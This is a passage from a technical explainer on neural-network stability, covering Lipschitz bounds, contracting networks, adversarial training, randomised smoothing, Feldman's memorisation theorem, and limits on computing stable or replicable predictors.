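Limiting the sensitivity of a more conventional network is harder. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports 97.1% accuracy on handwritten digits with a proven Lipschitz bound of 9.8. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the lowest bound in its comparison is about 52,500, with an accuracy of 66%. Even if the top class's score led the next by 10, that bound would guarantee the prediction only against input changes smaller than about 0.00013. The network's true sensitivity may be far lower, but the bound is too high to provide a useful guarantee.

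Language models with low Lipschitz bounds are still small and weak. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes models with up to 145 million parameters. One with a Lipschitz constant below 10 correctly predicted 21% of the tokens in internet text, and one with a constant below 2 correctly predicted 60% of those in Shakespeare. Weight decay and norm limits reduced accuracy less when the researchers trained with Muon, a newer method, instead of AdamW.

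A Lipschitz bound is also less useful for text than for images. If swapping a word for its synonym moves the input by a distance of 1, a Lipschitz constant of 10 allows the output to move by up to 10, which could easily change the next token. The bound would help more if synonyms had nearly identical vectors.

### Contracting networks

A recurrent network can have a similar guarantee if its internal state contracts. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2025), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, give simple conditions for this. Suppose two units have states x₁ and x₂ that change according to

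dx₁/dt = −x₁ + φ(0.4x₂ + u₁)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + φ(−0.4x₁ + u₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the inputs, and the activation function φ has slopes between 0 and 1. To check the condition, we put the connection strengths in a matrix, ignoring the minus sign of the connection between the two units. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 0.4, which is below 1, so the state contracts at a rate of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Changing each input by 0.01 therefore moves the final state of each unit by at most 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017. The guarantee holds for every such activation function, and it still holds if the engineer removes connections.

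Contraction also limits the network's memory. After ten units of time, at most 0.25% of a difference between two starting states remains. Such a network can't store a yes-or-no value indefinitely, because that would require two separate resting states for the same input. A task that depends on the first word of a long document would therefore be difficult for it.

Jaffe, Davydov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics*, build contraction into a network that learns motions, such as the strokes of handwriting. The state x moves towards a chosen end point x* with velocity A(x − x*), where

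A = −PᵀP + (Q − Qᵀ) − αI

Two neural networks compute the matrices P and Q from the current state. The first term can only reduce the distance to x*, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third shrinks it at rate α. Every run therefore approaches x* at least as fast as e^(−αt), whatever P and Q the training produces. Some contracting motions at first move farther from their end point in ordinary distance, so Jaffe and colleagues also train a change of coordinates. Their model reproduced recorded motions better than an earlier contracting model, but they tested it on handwriting, pendulums and paths on the Rosenbrock function, which are far simpler than language.

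### Training against attacks

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the most damaging altered version that an attack can find. In the linear bus classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.1, changing each pixel by 0.01 can lower the score by 10. Training on altered photographs is like training on scores that are 10 lower, so it tends to shrink any weight that adds more vulnerability than evidence.

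Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, because the network learns to ignore fragile features, such as a faint brightness pattern, and to rely on features such as wheels, even if these predict the label less accurately. It also takes extra computation, because the attack has to compute its own gradients for every batch.

It also gives no guarantee. Zaremba and colleagues report 71% accuracy under attack for a large ImageNet network, but this is an empirical result, and a better attack could lower it. In Howe and colleagues' language models, the protection carried over only partly to new kinds of attack.

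### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without changing the network's layers. It adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise in each pixel is normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the label "bus", then no change to the photograph shorter than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

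can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal probability function in the flip model. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and r is about 0.64.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between the noise around the original photograph and the noise around the altered one. If the photograph moves a distance d, the share of "bus" answers can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This lower bound is 75% at d = 0.3 and falls to 50% at d = 0.64.

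Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so the engineer has to estimate p. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the label "bus", we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces r to about 0.56. On a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, an r of 0.56 covers a change of 0.0056 in every pixel. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, r would be only about 1.2. The method uses about 1,000 times the computation of a single answer, and the network has to recognise photographs under noise far stronger than the changes the method guards against.

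Smoothing doesn't make every classifier steadier. Suppose the linear classifier, whose Lipschitz constant is 10, gives a photograph a score of 2. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives the score a standard deviation of 5, so 65.5% of the noisy copies score above zero. The formula then gives r = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is exactly the photograph's distance from the original decision boundary.

### Rare groups may need memorisation

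Methods that limit the influence of single examples can hurt performance on rare cases. Feldman defines a training procedure's memorisation score for an example as the probability that the trained network labels it correctly, minus that probability when the example is left out of training. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a uniformly stable procedure with constant ε has a memorisation score of at most ε for every example. Differential privacy imposes a similar limit.

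One of Feldman's examples shows why this can reduce accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 training photographs. Half of all photographs belong to 500 uncommon types, each making up 1 in 1,000 photographs, and the other half belong to 500,000 very rare types, each making up 1 in a million. A type's label is "bus" or "lorry" at random, so seeing other types doesn't help to predict it.

On average, about 684 types appear exactly once in the training data. About 184 of them are uncommon types that will account for 18.4% of future photographs, while the other 500 or so will hardly ever appear again. The learner can't tell which are which, so it has to memorise all 684 labels to get that 18.4% right. A learner that does not memorise single examples has to guess on these photographs and gets half of them wrong, which adds about 9 percentage points to its error.

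Feldman's theorem generalises this:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × expected number of single examples that the network gets wrong

Here a single example is one whose type appears once in the training data, and τ is the average frequency of such a type. Feldman also considers a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are then single. With ten classes, the best achievable error is about 15%, and failing to fit the single examples adds about 7 percentage points.

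The theorem covers error averaged over random assignments of frequencies and labels to types. It matters in practice only if a network can't predict a rare type's label from the other types. In the version for photographs that never repeat exactly, learning one example must also affect the network's answers on others of the same type.

Limiting memorisation can hurt small groups the most. Feldman compares two groups with 5,000 types each, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Limiting memorisation to one half adds 1.5 points to the error in the larger group and 3.5 points in the smaller one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites experiments on images and language that support the theory, but warns that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*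 (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of them.

Feldman's result doesn't rule out every kind of stability. A program that gives each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph memorises everything and depends on single examples. But it has no starting weights and gives identical results every time it is run on the same data.

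Memorising is even compatible with slow contraction. Suppose every correct answer is 1 or −1, and a model has a separate parameter for each type and a weight decay of 1/N, where N is the number of examples. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error then contracts at a rate of at least 1/N. For a type seen once, the model's output ends at half the correct value, which has the right sign, so the model labels it correctly. But at this rate, the stability theorem's bound no longer shrinks as N grows, so it can't guarantee a small gap. The objection therefore applies to stability strong enough to give a useful guarantee.

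### Stable networks that no algorithm can compute

A stable and accurate network may exist even if no training procedure can find it. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) prove this for problems related to medical imaging, where a network reconstructs an image from fewer measurements than the image has pixels. The network has to approximate the solutions of a standard optimisation problem that favours simple images.

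For any whole number K above 2 and any L, they construct a family of such problems with these properties:

- Networks exist that solve every problem in the family accurately.
- No algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute a network correct to K digits with a probability greater than one half.
- Some algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but no limit on the amount of training data is enough for it.
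- Some algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with at most L training samples.

With K = 3, for example, one correct digit is easy, two may require an arbitrarily large amount of data, and three are impossible. The algorithm can request its data to any finite precision but never receives exact values. The theorem covers specially constructed families of problems, which may not include a particular hospital's reconstruction problem. It concerns the accuracy of computed networks, not whether two training runs converge toward each other.

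The same work gives conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable and accurate networks. They require, roughly, that two simple images that look very different never produce nearly the same measurements. If a scanner violates this, a network can't be both stable and accurate. Suppose a scanner records only x₁ + 0.001x₂ from an image with two pixels. The images (1, 0) and (1, 1) give measurements of 1 and 1.001. A network that reconstructs both must change the second pixel by 1 when the measurement changes by 0.001, so it must be very sensitive to noise. Making the network more stable would lose this detail, but better measurements would help.

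The preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* shows this loss in practice. A network trained on images of ellipses was quite stable, but when the researchers added a detail unlike anything in its training data, the network removed it almost entirely. A tumour in a medical scan could be lost in the same way.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) presents a related theorem about classifiers. For many simple classification problems, training a network with a fixed architecture produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems. Because the theorem assumes a fixed architecture, it leaves open whether adapting the architecture to the problem could do better.

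### Limits on exact replication

Training can't always produce the same predictor from fresh data, however much data there is. In *Replicability and stability in learning*, Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) study how likely a learner is to produce its most common predictor when it trains on a new random sample from the same source. They ask how high a probability a learner can guarantee for every source that some rule in a given class fits perfectly, while still being able to reach any desired accuracy.

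If the class contains every way of labelling 100 types of photograph as "bus" or "lorry", an accurate learner can guarantee at most a 1% chance of producing one particular predictor. For a single cutoff on a finite scale, such as a minimum credit score, the limit is 50% once the scale is long enough. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that every learner has some data source on which it can't settle on one predictor. *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (2023) extends the definitions to data that no rule in the class fits perfectly, where replication is at least as hard.

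These limits apply to learning identical predictors on the hardest data source. Two loan models with cutoffs of 600.02 and 600.07 count as different, although they would disagree about almost no applicants. Churn can therefore be low even when exact replication is impossible. The theorem doesn't cover changes to a query, so it doesn't limit how smooth a network can be.

Chase and colleagues describe two ways around the limit. A learner can nearly always choose from a short fixed list of accurate predictors, with 100 entries in the first example and two in the second. Alternatively, separate runs can share their random choices. Suppose the bank rounds its cutoff to a multiple of 5 plus a random offset, and uses the same offset every month. The chance that a rounding boundary falls between 600.02 and 600.07 is 0.05/5, or 1%, so the two models have the same cutoff 99% of the time. The drawback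 is that rounding may move the cutoff by up to 2.5 points.

### Stability compared with scale

The table compares scale with the two kinds of stability.

| | More scale | Less sensitive training | Limited input sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | Nothing about a particular network | With differential privacy, a limit on the influence of one record | With Lipschitz layers or smoothing, an answer that stays the same within a known distance |
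| On which inputs | None, though gains are largest on common kinds of case | Any query, but the answers can still vary between runs | Any input, but only for small changes, and the answer may be wrong |
| At what cost | Often many times the resources to halve the errors | Little for warm-up, twice the training for SAM, many times for ensembles, and more errors with privacy | Lower accuracy, and about 1,000 times the computation per answer for smoothing |
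| At what model size | The largest language models | Routine in large language models for weight decay and warm-up, but their effect on stability measured only in much smaller models | Billions of parameters for images, 145 million for Lipschitz language models, about 12 billion for adversarial training |

Scale has improved average performance more than stability has, but only stability provides guarantees. Those guarantees cover very small changes to images. Users of language models mostly face rewordings and unfamiliar tasks, for which no comparable guarantee exists at a useful size.

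Lipschitz layers and larger networks can also support each other. By the law of robustness, a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, but having them doesn't ensure that gradient descent finds a smooth fit. Lipschitz layers can enforce smoothness, and a larger network can recover some of the accuracy lost to that constraint. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, *LipNeXt* reports clear gains from making its networks deeper and wider.

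More data can reduce the accuracy lost to stability. In Feldman's example with 5,000 types, raising the number of examples from 10,000 to 50,000 cut the error added by limiting memorisation from 3.5 to 1.5 points, and the best achievable error from 11.3% to 1.8%. With more examples of each type, the learner depends less on any single one. The two kinds of stability can also work together. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in guarantees, cites a method that uses Lipschitz networks to train privately without shortening individual gradients.

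Classifying the overturned school bus reliably requires both stability and relevant training data. A Lipschitz network trained without overturned buses might label one a "snowplough" and guarantee the same wrong label for every nearby photograph. Training it on overturned buses could correct the label, and the Lipschitz bound would then protect the correct label against small changes to the image. If the training set contained only one such photograph, the training procedure would also have to let that single example change what the network learned.
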